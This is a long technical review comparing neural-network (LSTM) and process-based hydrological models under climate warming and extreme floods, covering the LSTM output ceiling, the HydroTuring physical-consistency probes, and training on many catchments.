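The warming test gave a different ranking. With Hamon PET, predicted mean flow in the typical catchment fell by 17% to 25%, depending on the model. With Priestley–Taylor PET, the process-based models predicted declines of only 6% to 9%, but the LSTM still predicted a 20% decline. Its response was almost the same even though the increase in PET was much smaller, which suggests it was relying on temperature. The mass-conserving version was also fairly insensitive to the choice of PET, so conserving mass didn't fix this. Only the version with the PET limit responded to both formulas much as the process-based models did.

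The LSTM trained on 531 American catchments predicted an even larger loss, with a median decline of 25% across its 29 catchments in the Great Lakes basin. Its training data included much warmer places, but those places were also sunnier. Training on many rivers did not prevent the model from predicting an excessive loss in this experiment, although Martel and colleagues argue that such training makes LSTMs a good choice for climate studies.

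The LSTM's errors in California and around the Great Lakes also have opposite signs, so a user can't correct them with a fixed adjustment. Under warming, the LSTM sometimes predicted more runoff in California, while around the Great Lakes it predicted too large a decrease.

Process-based models can also be a misleading standard of comparison, because their results depend on how the user calculates PET before the model runs. With Hamon PET, they lost too much water, about as much as the LSTM, so their more realistic result came from the energy-based PET formula and not from their water stores. Many HBV users instead supply fixed monthly averages of PET, which leave out warming and can therefore give too little drying.

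PET is also an uncertain upper limit on evaporation in real catchments. In *Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling of Catchment-Scale Precipitation-Storage-Runoff Dynamics* (2025), a model that capped evaporation at estimated PET had a KGE-based skill score below zero in 45 of 513 American catchments. Low scores were especially common in the western mountains. The study used the version without the cap as its baseline and did not determine whether the PET estimates or the model's design caused the low scores.

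### The referees' objections

Three referees published comments on the preprint of the Great Lakes study, *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall-runoff projections* (2023). Daniel Klotz, who helped develop the first LSTMs for rivers, recommended publication but questioned what the test could prove. Adding exactly 4 °C to every day while leaving radiation, wind and humidity unchanged is itself an input shift, because it produces weather that no catchment has had or will have. Klotz's own group had not run such experiments because statistical learning assumes that new data resemble old data, and they knew that an ordinary network can't handle arbitrary changes in how its inputs relate to each other.

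The objection helps explain the LSTM's failure but doesn't fully excuse it, because greenhouse warming is expected to raise temperature without a matching rise in sunlight. The old relation between the two will therefore weaken, and a network that can't separate them will have trouble with real projections too. Klotz is right, however, that the exact size of the error may be different in those projections, because humidity and other inputs would change along with temperature. Wi and Steinschneider accepted this limitation in the final paper and recommended further tests with realistic combinations of weather, for example from climate models.

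Shijie Jiang objected that the study concentrated on PET and neglected snowmelt, which also depends on temperature and matters in this region. He also thought a uniform rise in temperature should not be called climate change. The final title describes the work as a sensitivity analysis. Snow remains a weak point in the comparison because, in the typical catchment, the process-based models shifted the year's flow earlier by about a week more than the Great Lakes networks did, and nobody knows which is right.

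Larisa Tarasova asked why the study used only one PET formula of each kind, and pointed out that the LSTM trained on 531 catchments had different inputs from the others. Her most serious objection was that the conceptual models sometimes differed more from each other than from the neural networks, which made them a doubtful baseline. This is clearest for low flows. With Priestley–Taylor PET, HBV and HYMOD mostly predicted increases, while the Sacramento model predicted declines. The objection is weaker for mean flow, because all three models predicted losses within three percentage points of each other.

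The result can also depend on which inputs are changed. In another version of the test, Wi and Steinschneider updated the fixed attributes describing each catchment's climate, such as average temperature and share of snow, as well as the daily weather. The Great Lakes networks then predicted more runoff in 15% to 40% of catchments, even though this approach seems more consistent than changing the daily weather alone. The LSTM trained on 531 catchments was much more stable, probably because its training data covered a wider range of attributes.

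### HydroTuring's 37 probes

Most perturbation tests have used a few models and whatever rules their authors chose, so their results are hard to compare. *HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a shared set of 37 tests, called probes. Of these, 24 concern the conservation of water, seven energy, and six momentum, mostly the physics of channel flow.

Two simple models fitted to the same daily runoff record illustrate the need for such tests. One conserves water and reaches an NSE of 0.97. The other loses 15% of its incoming water to a hidden leak, but the fit alone would not reveal this because its NSE is still 0.93, far above the 0.75 that a widely used guideline rates as very good.

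Some probes check a single run, for instance whether it obeys the water balance. Eighteen others compare two or more runs. One of these warms the air by 3 °C in one run and cools it by 3 °C in another, with the same precipitation. Runoff must fall in the warmer run and rise in the cooler one, each time by at least a tenth of the change in evaporative demand. Another adds a 120 mm storm and checks that runoff is not lower on any later day.

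Li and colleagues designed the probes to be hard to pass by accident or by tuning. The model runs in a sealed container and receives only the weather and a description of the catchment, not the pass criteria. A program generates new weather for each run, so there is no fixed dataset to memorise, and the random seed is recorded so that anyone can reproduce a failure. Each probe uses at least three of these generated cases, and the model must pass them all.

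They also tested the probes themselves, using 18 reference models with correct physics and 59 they had deliberately broken. A probe enters the benchmark only if the correct models assigned to it pass and the broken ones fail for the intended reason. One broken model repeats the seasonal average whatever the weather. Another always sets its storage to the value that balances the water budget, but the storage drifts outside its physical limits. A third never lets runoff exceed 25 mm a day. In ten random cases, this third model passed the extreme-rain probe four times, so a single case would not be enough. Of the 120 possible sets of three cases, 116 would expose it.

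Such checks also help justify the pass thresholds. A model passes the probe for overall water balance if its error is at most 5% of precipitation. The largest error among the real models was 2.5%, and the leaking model's was 15%, so any threshold between these values would have given the same pass-or-fail results.

### Results for 32 models

Li and colleagues ran 32 models: three of the correct reference models, 22 process-based models and seven AI-based models. The three reference models passed every probe that applied to them. None of the other models scored on at least five probes passed all of theirs.

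| | Passed | Scored | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct references | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Process-based models | 302 | 398 | 76% |
| AI-based models | 98 | 133 | 74% |

Li and colleagues conclude that a model's class does not predict its physical consistency. That is a fair conclusion about process-based models, which ranged from 7 to 21 passes out of 22, but it is less secure for neural networks. Five of the seven AI-based entries are copies of one mass-conserving network, saved at different stages of training, and together they passed 78 of 101 probes. The other two, an LSTM and a hybrid that contains HBV's stores, together passed 20 of 32. Only the LSTM lacks explicit stores, so the similar percentages are weak evidence about ordinary neural networks.

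All the models passed the long-term water balance test, but some responded wrongly to changed inputs or produced impossible internal values. For example, the process-based model HYPE stored 363 mm of water in soil that could hold only 320 mm, and SHUD simulated evaporation at 1.27 times the available potential evapotranspiration (PET). Some models also balanced their water over ten years but not during individual storms. The Chinese model XAJ had a total error of only 2.5% but failed the balance check in 133 of 1,316 rainfall events.

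The most frequently failed probe removes 380 mm of water for irrigation over ten years. Of the 27 models scored on it, 20 showed no change in any part of their water budget. This failure is serious for anyone planning water use in a dry region but matters much less for a mountain catchment without irrigation. The overall percentages are hard to interpret because they count it the same as every other failure.

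Results from the mass-conserving network confirm that a model can obey one physical law and still break others. All five copies conserved water almost perfectly, but each failed two to six other probes. The copy saved after 27 passes through the training data failed two, and the one saved after 2,707 failed six. In the later copy, doubling the rain in a storm increased runoff by 1.17 times the added rain. The hybrid responded correctly to extreme rain and warming, but in one control run it produced 10,040 mm of runoff from 8,686 mm of rain.

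Of the 1,184 combinations of model and probe, 49% had no score, usually because the model did not output something the probe needed, such as soil moisture or evaporation. A model that outputs only river flow therefore has fewer chances to fail. Li and colleagues reasonably recommend that modellers report more of what happens inside their models.

### A flood-forecasting LSTM

The LSTM in the comparison uses publicly released weights from the line of models behind Google's global flood forecasts. It reports only flow, so the benchmark could score it on just 11 of the 37 probes. It failed six:

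| Test | Requirement | LSTM's result |
|---|---|---|
| Same weather in hourly and daily steps | Runoff volumes differ by at most 10% of precipitation | 73.8% |
| Largest storm scaled up to ten times | At least 10% of added rain runs off | 7% |
| Two years without rain | Runoff keeps declining | Stays near 0.3 mm a day |
| Air 3 °C warmer or cooler | Runoff changes by at least 0.10 mm per mm of changed demand | 0.088 mm |
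| Snow falls as rain instead | Runoff changes by at most 5% of that precipitation | 8.4% less |
| A 120 mm storm added | No later day has less runoff | Up to 0.18 mm a day less |

The drought and storm failures are more worrying in a changing climate than the failure on hourly data. The network has no input for the length of a time step, so it treats each hour as a day, but users can avoid this error by supplying only daily data. In two years without rain, the network's predicted flow never falls below 0.3 mm a day, which would look reassuring in a drought plan. Its weak response to large storms raises the question of whether it can predict record floods, which needs separate tests.

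The LSTM narrowly failed the warming test. Runoff moved in the right direction in all five cases, but in three the response was below the limit. A correct reference model responded about twice as strongly, so the LSTM's response is probably too weak, but whether 0.088 counts as a failure depends on Li and colleagues' choice of 0.10 as the limit. The response grew when they also updated the fixed climate attributes, which means the network had learned part of its sensitivity to climate through those attributes.

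The LSTM did pass the other five probes. It didn't respond to a storm before the storm arrived, settled to a steady flow under constant weather, and kept total runoff within physical limits. It also produced more runoff from wetter ground and gave the same depth of runoff when the catchment's area changed.

### When the test catchment is itself unfamiliar

Most of the probes use one invented catchment of 250 square kilometres, with weather that matches no real place. This makes the correct physical response easier to establish. But the training data for a network trained on real rivers may include nothing like this catchment, so the test can also be an input shift. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't always tell whether a network fails because it learned the physics wrongly or because the inputs are unfamiliar.

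The problem is greatest for the LSTM, whose usual inputs include radiation and air pressure. The probes don't supply these, so Li and colleagues derived them from the other weather data. They also set some catchment attributes to their averages in the training data. The verdicts therefore apply to the network with these substitutes, not to the forecasting system that Google runs. The choice of substitute can change a verdict. In an early run of the hybrid, switching one attribute that the probe didn't provide to another reasonable value changed two verdicts and cut the variability of the simulated runoff (its standard deviation divided by its mean) from 1.1 to 0.07.

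This problem affects process-based models less, because the user can set the soil capacity to the value used in the test, whereas a neural network has to infer how a catchment with that capacity behaves from the rivers it was trained on. Li and colleagues plan further tests with the attributes of real catchments, but the weather will still be artificial.

The benchmark's rules are public, so a developer could train a model to satisfy them, although an evaluator can add private probes. The results for energy come from only a few models, and some of those results are provisional because the radiation the probes supply may not match what the models calculate. Li and colleagues recommend the benchmark as a quick check before deployment, alongside ordinary comparisons with measured flow.

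Someone planning to use an LSTM on a particular river can avoid much of the uncertainty by running the same kind of test there. The river's real weather record can serve as the control, and the tester can raise the temperature one degree at a time. Many records already include cool and warm years that differ by at least 1 °C, so if the response is wrong at that step, unfamiliar temperatures are probably not the cause. If the response goes wrong only at 4 °C, the network may still be usable for the next decade or two, but not for a projection to the end of the century.

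## Testing a model beyond the largest flood in its record

A model can respond sensibly to warming and still underestimate a record flood by half. Floods of that size determine how high a levee must be and when to evacuate a valley, but any one river's record contains very few of them. The 100-year flood is the flood with a 1% chance of being equaled or exceeded in any given year. A ten-year test period has only about a 10% chance of including a flood that large, so a median score across hundreds of catchments is very weak evidence of how well a model predicts such floods.

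Even when the test period includes a flood larger than any in the training record, badly underestimating it barely lowers the average score. Suppose a ten-year record of daily flows has a variance of 4, in millimetres per day squared, so the denominator of the NSE formula is 3,650 × 4 = 14,600. If the largest flood peaks at 50 mm a day and the model predicts 25 mm, the squared error is 625. This lowers NSE by only about 0.04, say from 0.80 to 0.76.

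### The highest flow an LSTM can predict

A standard LSTM has a maximum flow that it cannot exceed, whatever the weather. The limit comes from its last two steps. Each number in the cell state, c, produces one output, h:

h = o × tanh(c)

The output gate o lies between 0 and 1, and tanh is an S-shaped function whose values always lie between −1 and 1. So h stays between −1 and 1 too, however large c becomes. The network then takes a weighted sum of these outputs and converts it to millimetres per day:

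flow = m + s × (b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …)

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of flow in the training data, while b and the weights w are learned. The sum is largest when every h is at 1 or −1, whichever matches the sign of its weight. The flow therefore cannot exceed

m + s × (b + |w₁| + |w₂| + …)

This expression does not include rainfall. In *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024) point out that the limit depends on the training data, because training on higher flows leads to larger weights. Anyone with access to a trained network can calculate its limit from the weights.

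Take an invented network with four outputs, a mean flow of 2 mm a day, a standard deviation of 4 and b = 0:

| | Weight | Output at the ceiling | Output in a severe flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 3.0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| h₂ | −2.0 | −1 | −0.90 |
| h₃ | 1.5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| h₄ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Weighted sum | | 7.0 | 5.35 |
| Flow (mm per day) | | 30.0 | 23.4 |

The severe flood stays well below the ceiling mainly because of h₃. If that output tracks melting snow, for instance, an autumn rainstorm will not push it to 1. A real network has dozens or hundreds of outputs with different roles, and they are unlikely to all reach their limits on the same day.

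The flow also responds less as c₁ rises. With the output gate fully open, raising c₁ from 1 to 2 adds 2.4 mm to the flow, but raising it from 2 to 3 adds less than 0.4 mm. The gates restrict the response further, because new content enters the cell state as i × c̃, which always lies between −1 and 1. One day of rain can therefore add less than 1 to any number in the cell state, whether 100 mm falls or 1,000 mm.

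HBV has no such ceiling, because its groundwater stores have unlimited capacity and any water that doesn't evaporate must eventually reach the river. An LSTM trained on many rivers has one ceiling for all of them, expressed as a depth of water over the catchment. This ceiling may be too low for a steep, wet river, though a dry lowland river never comes near it.

### Accuracy on floods withheld from training

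Other models also have trouble with large floods, so a ceiling doesn't necessarily make an LSTM worse than the alternatives. In *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) tested this on 498 American catchments. They trained an LSTM only on years whose highest flow had a return period of five years or less, then tested it on years with larger floods. They also removed the year before each flood year from the training data, because the network uses 365 days of past weather.

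They compared it with an LSTM that conserves water mass, the Sacramento model, and the National Water Model, the process-based model that the US government runs. The median results for the flood years were:

| | LSTM | Mass-conserving LSTM | Sacramento | National Water Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSE | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Bias in the highest 2% of flows | −17% | −24% | −31% | −20% |
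| Error in the timing of peaks (days) | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

The LSTM was the most accurate on all three measures. Constraining it to conserve mass made it less accurate. Frame and colleagues had expected the constraint to help when rainfall exceeded anything in its training data, because it forces the network to store or release the extra water, which an ordinary LSTM can lose.

Two later papers describe this experiment differently. *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2025) reports that the LSTM outperformed process-based models on extreme events. *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks* (Baste, Klotz and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on the most extreme events, the LSTM beat one of the two process-based models and was slightly worse than the other.

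The original results are more mixed than either summary. The LSTM's average error at the flood peak was smaller than the Sacramento model's at every return period. It was also smaller than the National Water Model's for floods with return periods of 5–25 years and for the rarest floods, those over 100 years, but slightly larger for those of 25–50 and 50–100 years. The National Water Model had an advantage because government staff had calibrated it on 2009–2013, which falls within the test period, without leaving out large floods.

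The rarest classes are small, with 91 yearly peaks in the 50–100-year class and 84 in the class above 100 years. Frame and colleagues estimated the return periods from records of 26 to 116 years, so some floods may be in the wrong class. The experiment is good evidence that LSTMs don't fail as soon as a flood exceeds those in their training data, but weak evidence about which model best predicts a 100-year flood.

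The ranking also depends on which LSTM is used and on the time step. *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation* (Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues, 2026) counted how many floods with a return period of 50 years or more each model simulated to within 20% in size and three hours in timing. A newer version of the National Water Model simulated nearly twice as many floods that accurately as an LSTM system built for government use. However, that LSTM performed poorly in general, with a median hourly NSE of 0.36 compared with 0.46 for the National Water Model.

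### How far the largest peaks fall short

Being more accurate than other models is of limited value if they all fail to predict the flood. The LSTM of Frame and colleagues underestimated the highest 2% of flows by 17%. That figure covers about seven days a year, many of them well below the peak, and the peaks of the rarest floods are harder to simulate.

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues repeated the experiment on 531 catchments. They compared an LSTM, HBV and a hybrid in which an LSTM sets the parameters of 16 copies of HBV. Removing the buffer years left 9,489 catchment-years for training and 3,429 for testing. Over the whole test period, the median NSE was 0.75 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV.

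For floods with return periods above 50 years, typical errors at the peak were close to 60% in all three models. A model that underestimates by that much predicts 40 mm a day when the peak is 100 mm. The LSTM's large advantage over HBV in average scores had almost disappeared for these largest floods. For return periods above 25 years, the difference between the LSTM and the hybrid was smaller than the difference between two copies of the same model trained from different random starting weights.

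The models failed for different reasons. The LSTM could not predict more than 83.9 mm a day, whatever the weather input, and its highest prediction in any catchment was 78.9 mm. In a group of very wet catchments in the Pacific Northwest, the hybrid was more accurate for floods with return periods of more than 100 years. Seven of the ten catchments there with the largest errors had floods above the LSTM's limit.

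HBV and the hybrid can predict higher flows, but their stores released the water too slowly in some intense storms. Rain has to pass through at least one store before it reaches the river, which flattens a sudden peak. The hybrid could adjust BETA from day to day, but BETA reached the end of its permitted range. This may also explain why the LSTM tended to do better in the dry centre of the country, where rain from short, intense storms can run straight off the surface.

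Errors in the data also contributed. In two of the largest floods, both in Oregon, the river carried away more water than the precipitation data recorded. Either the gauges missed some of the rain or old snow melted during the storm. As with missing snowfall, a model that conserves water can't make up the difference, but an LSTM may be able to.

Withholding large floods makes the test harsher than real use, because a forecaster would train on every flood available. It also tends to lower the highest flow the LSTM can predict. But it does not fully explain why the LSTM underestimates high flows. When Frame and colleagues trained the LSTM on ordinary blocks of years, with large floods included, it still underestimated the highest 2% of flows, by 18% in one test period and 7% in another.

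### Storms larger than any on record

An engineer designing a spillway needs to know what a model predicts for a storm far outside its record. Baste and colleagues trained five LSTMs on 196 Swiss catchments, keeping all floods in the training data, and averaged their predictions. They then selected 201 days of very heavy rain in 25 catchments and replaced the rain with larger amounts from official Swiss estimates for return periods of 50, 100 and 300 years and durations of one, three and five days.

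The LSTM could not predict more than 73 mm of streamflow a day. Its training data included 66 days above that limit, the largest being a 183 mm flood on a small stream in central Switzerland in August 2005. The network processed each of these days 20 times during training and still could not reproduce them. In the storm tests, its highest prediction was 60 mm, after 304 mm of rain in one day. Baste and colleagues then tried 1,000 mm of rain a day for up to five days, which is physically absurd for Switzerland, and the prediction did not rise above 60 mm.

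The flattening started within the range of plausible storms. In the three catchments that responded most strongly, the 300-year storm had 39% more rain than the 50-year storm, but the LSTM's peak was only 6% higher. The peak of a hybrid containing HBV was 51% higher. A larger storm normally saturates more ground, so the share of rain that runs off should rise or at least stay the same, but in the LSTM it fell. Li and colleagues found a similar weakness with their extreme-rain probe.

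Baste and colleagues also examined whether large values of the cell state c explained the flattening. During one-day storms, at most about half to three-quarters of the outputs were close to their limits, and this share barely changed as the rain increased. The gates were more important in most of these storms. Either the input gate kept the new rain out of the cell state or the forget gate discarded much of what was already there. Three-day storms gave the cell state more time to build up, and the gap between the LSTM and the hybrid was smaller.

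The storms are invented, so there are no measured river flows to show which prediction is right. Baste and colleagues changed only the rain, and they applied rainfall estimates for a single station to a whole catchment, which probably makes some storms too large. The hybrid is not a reliable standard either, because its stores make runoff grow roughly in proportion to rain, while a real catchment may respond more strongly. These objections make the exact shortfall uncertain, but they don't cast doubt on the ceiling, which holds for any input.

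When given the actual rain for the 201 days, the same LSTM was slightly more accurate than the hybrid, with a typical error of 1.08 mm a day compared with 1.22 mm. This largely resolves the apparent conflict with Frame and colleagues. An LSTM can be the best available model for most floods that have occurred, including some larger than those in its training data, but unsuitable for calculating the effect of a 300-year storm on a very wet catchment. It might be a reasonable choice for daily flood warnings, but dam engineers should not rely on it alone.

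### Remedies tried by 2026

The ceiling results from training and is not a fixed property of LSTMs, because nothing prevents the weights from growing. Training usually minimises the squared error over all days, and the 66 days above the ceiling made up about 0.01% of the Swiss data. Baste and colleagues suggest that fitting those days may have made the network less accurate on ordinary days, or that errors in the flood data may have hindered the fit, but they could not separate these causes.

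Training on more rivers raises the ceiling considerably. Kratzert and colleagues compared one LSTM trained on 531 American catchments with 531 LSTMs trained on one catchment each. During the test years, more than 6,000 daily flows were above the ceilings of the single-river networks, but only ten were above that of the shared network. That almost removes the ceiling as an obstacle to matching past flows, though the network may still flatten well below it. Baste and colleagues measured both limits for networks of different sizes:

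| Network | Ceiling (mm per day) | Highest prediction in storm tests | Largest flow in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 outputs, Swiss rivers | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| 256 outputs, Swiss rivers | 120 | 76 | 183 |
| 64 outputs, Swiss and American rivers | 115 | 84 | 299 |
| 256 outputs, Swiss and American rivers | 193 | 110 | 299 |

Training a larger network on more rivers nearly doubled the highest prediction, but it was still well below the largest Swiss flood, and predictions still flattened as rain increased. The ceiling rose faster than the highest prediction, so a user who checks only the ceiling may be too optimistic. Running the network on a few design storms is a better check.

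Changing the loss function, the measure of error that training minimises, achieved much less. Baste and colleagues added a penalty for the single largest squared error. The ceiling rose above 100 mm, but the highest prediction for a 300-year storm rose only from 60 to 63 mm, and the median NSE fell from 0.84 to 0.75. They also tried the sLSTM, a newer design whose input and forget gates use exponential functions, hoping that more of the storm input would reach the cell state, but its highest prediction was lower, at 52 mm. Replacing tanh with a function that has no upper limit made training unstable.

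Hybrids have produced larger improvements on real floods. The hourly model of Yang and colleagues combines HBV with learned parameters and separately calculates how water travels down the river network. For floods with return periods above 100 years, its typical peak error was 39%, compared with 59% for an hourly LSTM. Part of this improvement may come from the rainfall data, which differed between the two models. The LSTM had a slightly higher median NSE, at 0.73 compared with 0.71.

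Yang and colleagues also added a fast runoff path to their hybrid, which HBV lacks, for rain that falls faster than the ground can absorb it. Median NSE rose only from 0.706 to 0.710, but peak errors fell at every return period, most of all for sharp floods in small, dry catchments. A developer who looked only at NSE would probably have rejected the change.

Song, Sawadekar and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-informed, Differentiable hydrologic models for capturing unseen extreme events*, likewise found that a hybrid based on HBV underestimated peaks less than an LSTM did. They suggest this is because of the hybrid's water balance and the way water moves between its stores. The water balance can't be the whole explanation, because the mass-conserving LSTM of Frame and colleagues underestimated high flows more than the ordinary LSTM did.

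Probabilistic models instead predict a range of flows with their probabilities. Google's flood forecasts use a mixture of probability distributions, according to *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (Shams Eddin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Other groups use diffusion models, which turn random noise into many possible flow sequences. The diffusion model in *HydroDiffusion* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) made better seven-day forecasts than an earlier one across 531 American catchments, but a model that forecasts better overall does not necessarily predict flood peaks better.

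An LSTM that forecasts a range of flows can assign some probability to flows above the ceiling on its central estimate. For example, if the network predicts 60 mm a day and its errors follow a Laplace distribution (a symmetric curve with long tails) with a scale of 20 mm, the forecast gives a 7% chance of more than 100 mm, which could be enough to prompt a warning. But the same bounded outputs determine both the centre and the width of the range. Once those outputs stop changing, the range does too, so doubling the rain may leave the chance at 7%.

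Wider ranges also increase the risk of false alarms. *QDeepGR4J* (2025) describes a hybrid of a neural network and the conceptual model GR4J that predicts upper and lower bounds for the flow. Its bounds captured flood peaks better than the comparison model's did, but greatly overestimated some peaks.

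## Training on many rivers to cover future conditions

Training on more rivers raises the highest flow an LSTM can predict. It may also prepare the model for a warmer climate, because one catchment's weather in 2080 may already be normal in another. This is the main argument for using learned models in climate studies.

### Montréal's future and Philadelphia's present

Montréal averages about 7 °C and 1,000 mm of precipitation a year. Philadelphia, about 600 km further south, averages about 14 °C and 1,100 mm. If Montréal warms by 7 °C and becomes 10% wetter, which is within the range of projections for the region under very high emissions, its yearly averages will be close to Philadelphia's today. A model fitted only to streams near Montréal would have to extrapolate to that climate, while one also trained on streams near Philadelphia would already have data from similar winters and summers.

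Ecologists call this substituting space for time, because it uses differences between places to predict changes in one place. The warmer place has to match the expected future climate in each season, as well as on average over the year. Philadelphia is about 10 °C warmer than Montréal in January but only about 4 °C warmer in July, so it is a good guide to Montréal's future only if Montréal's winters warm much more than its summers. Northern winters generally do warm faster than northern summers.

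In the invented catchment used earlier, runoff is the square of rainfall divided by 2,500. A straight line fitted to years with 800 to 1,200 mm of rain was 39% too low in a year with 600 mm. Adding a drier catchment that follows the same rule would extend the data to 600 mm, and a flexible model could then learn the curve. But if the drier catchment has deeper soil and produces half as much runoff from the same rain, a model with no information about soil would predict 72 mm for the first catchment instead of 144 mm. That error of 50% is larger than the straight line's.

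### One network for hundreds of rivers

A model trained on many catchments needs information about how they differ. In *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning*, Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019) gave an LSTM 27 fixed attributes of each catchment, describing its climate, vegetation, soil and terrain. Across 531 American catchments, the attributes raised the median NSE from 0.64 to 0.76 and reduced the number of catchments with an NSE of zero or below from 20 to 2.

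They also built a variant in which the attributes alone set the input gate:

i = σ(W × attributes + b)

W and b are learned, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each catchment gets its own fixed set of 256 gate values, which control how strongly new information enters each part of the cell state. Two catchments with similar attributes use similar parts of the network, so what the network learns from one also applies to the other. This variant had a median NSE of 0.74, which was slightly less accurate than the ordinary LSTM.

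Process-based models had never performed this well with shared parameters. VIC and mHM, two process-based models that used one set of rules to turn catchment attributes into parameters, had median NSEs of 0.31 and 0.53 on 447 of the catchments. The LSTM variant reached 0.74 on the same catchments, and it also outperformed models that other groups had calibrated separately for each river.

*Using LSTMs for climate change assessment studies on droughts and floods* (2019) soon applied the same variant to climate questions. It argued that calibrating a model on one river's past ignores how a new climate changes the catchment itself. A network that uses catchment attributes can in principle represent these changes, but only if someone supplies the future attributes.

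By 2024, Kratzert and colleagues had concluded that hydrologists should never train an LSTM on a single river. LSTMs are most accurate when trained on many rivers, unlike process-based models, which are usually most accurate when calibrated on one. The median NSE was still rising with all 531 catchments in the training set, so even 531 was probably too few. Yet Kratzert and colleagues surveyed 150 papers from 2021 to 2023 and found that 122 used models trained on individual catchments.

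Networks trained on groups of similar catchments did better than networks trained on random groups of the same size, but on average neither did as well as the network trained on all the catchments. In some catchments a smaller training set gave better results, and Kratzert and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which ones. A planner working on one river therefore can't assume that the network trained on the most catchments will be the best one there.

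These scores also come from a climate much like the training climate. Both studies trained on 1999–2008 and tested on 1989–1999, using the same rivers. They show that an LSTM can learn from many places at once, which is necessary for substituting space for time, but they don't test whether the substitution works.

### Predicting floods where nobody measures the river

Estimating flow on an ungauged river is a closer test, because the network has to apply what it learned elsewhere. In *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2024) trained LSTMs on data from 5,680 gauges around the world. They divided the gauges into ten random groups and predicted flow at each group with networks trained on the other nine, using different years for training and testing. They compared the results with GloFAS, the EU Copernicus programme's global flood forecasting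 system.

The score was F1, which combines the share of predicted floods that occurred with the share of actual floods that the model predicted. If a river has ten floods and a model makes eight predictions, five of them correct, those shares are 63% and 50%, and F1 is 0.56. For floods with a return period of two years, the LSTM had a higher F1 than GloFAS at 70% of gauges. For ten-year floods, its F1 was higher at 49% of gauges and at least equal at 76%. For floods with return periods of up to five years, the LSTM's forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's estimates for the current day. GloFAS had an advantage in the comparison because its developers had calibrated it on some of the test gauges.

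However, the score is a poor measure of how well a model predicts the size of a flood. Nearing and colleagues calculated flood thresholds separately for the simulated and measured flows, and counted a success when each crossed its own threshold within two days of the other. A model whose flows were all 40% too low could still score perfectly. This scoring is reasonable for warnings, which depend on recognising an unusual flood in time, but good scores don't contradict the evidence that LSTMs underestimate large peaks.

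Nearing and colleagues' main results come from tests on randomly chosen groups of rivers, so a test river often had neighbours in the training data. A future climate may have no close match there. They also ran tests that withheld entire climate zones and continents, which are closer to the problem of a changed climate. Their work underlies a public service that issues seven-day forecasts in more than 80 countries.

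### A thousand extra catchments for a warmer north-east

In *Assessing the adequacy of traditional hydrological models for climate change impact studies*, Martel, Brissette and colleagues (2025) make the most direct attempt to use other places as a guide to future climate. They studied 148 snowy catchments in north-eastern North America and trained two LSTMs of the same design. The regional LSTM trained only on these catchments, while the continental one also trained on 1,000 others, many of them further south. Average temperatures ranged from 0.5 to 11.1 °C in the original catchments and from −9.1 to 21.8 °C in the additional ones.

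They compared the networks with four conceptual models (GR4J, HMETS, HSAMI and MOHYSE) calibrated separately on each catchment. In the test years, 2008–2012, the continental LSTM had a median NSE of 0.76, the regional one about 0.71, and the best conceptual model 0.63. Training on the extra rivers therefore improved accuracy in the present climate, even though most of those rivers were in other climates.

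Martel and colleagues then changed the weather data in four separate experiments, warming every day by 3 °C or 6 °C, or raising or lowering precipitation by 20%. Warming changed yearly flow more in the regional LSTM than in the conceptual models, but less in the continental LSTM. Compared with the conceptual models, both networks responded less to warming in spring and summer, much more to warming in autumn, and less to changes in precipitation.

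For a more realistic test, they ran all six models with weather from 22 climate models for 2070–2099, assuming very high emissions. Typical warming ranged from 3.9 °C to 8.7 °C across the climate models, and precipitation increased by 6% to 20%. The river models projected fairly similar changes in yearly flow, but the LSTMs projected much larger declines in autumn and smaller changes in the other seasons than the other river models did. A reservoir operator would plan differently depending on which projection is right, but could not see the disagreement in the yearly totals.

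The experiments don't fully support the claim that LSTMs are less sensitive to climate. When Martel and colleagues compared results from the three hottest and the three coolest climate models, yearly flow differed more between the two groups in the LSTMs than in the conceptual models. Hotter climate models also tend to be wetter, so this comparison mixes the effects of temperature and precipitation, which the simple experiments had separated.

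### Comparing the response to rainfall with published estimates

No one can measure flow in 2080, so Martel and colleagues looked for indirect evidence on which response was more realistic. One source was precipitation elasticity, the percentage change in flow for each 1% change in precipitation. In a catchment that receives 1,000 mm a year, half of which reaches the river, 20% more precipitation adds 200 mm. With an elasticity of 1.55, flow rises by 31%, or 155 mm, and the other 45 mm evaporates. At 1.77, flow rises by 177 mm and only 23 mm evaporates.

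Martel and colleagues compared their models with earlier estimates by Chiew and others from measured flows, which included 20 catchments in the study region:

| | Median elasticity | Catchments below 2 | Catchments below 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR4J | 1.77 | 76% | 7% |
| HMETS | 1.72 | 82% | 16% |
| HSAMI | 1.65 | 83% | 23% |
| Regional LSTM | 1.51 | 89% | 48% |
| Continental LSTM | 1.55 | 92% | 37% |
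| Estimates from measured flows | | 95% | 75% |

Both LSTMs are closer to the measured estimates than these three conceptual models. But the table doesn't show that the additional 1,000 catchments helped, because the regional LSTM is closer on one measure and the continental LSTM on the other. A weak model can also have a realistic elasticity. MOHYSE, which Martel and colleagues consider the weakest of their models, had an elasticity close to the LSTMs'.

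Twenty catchments are a small sample, and the estimates from measured flows compare individual years. Some of the water from a wet year stays in the ground until the next, so these estimates may understate the effect of the lasting increase in precipitation that the models simulated. A low elasticity could also result from the flattening that other researchers found when they gave LSTMs very heavy rain. The comparison therefore favours the LSTMs only slightly.

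### Comparing future rivers with present ones

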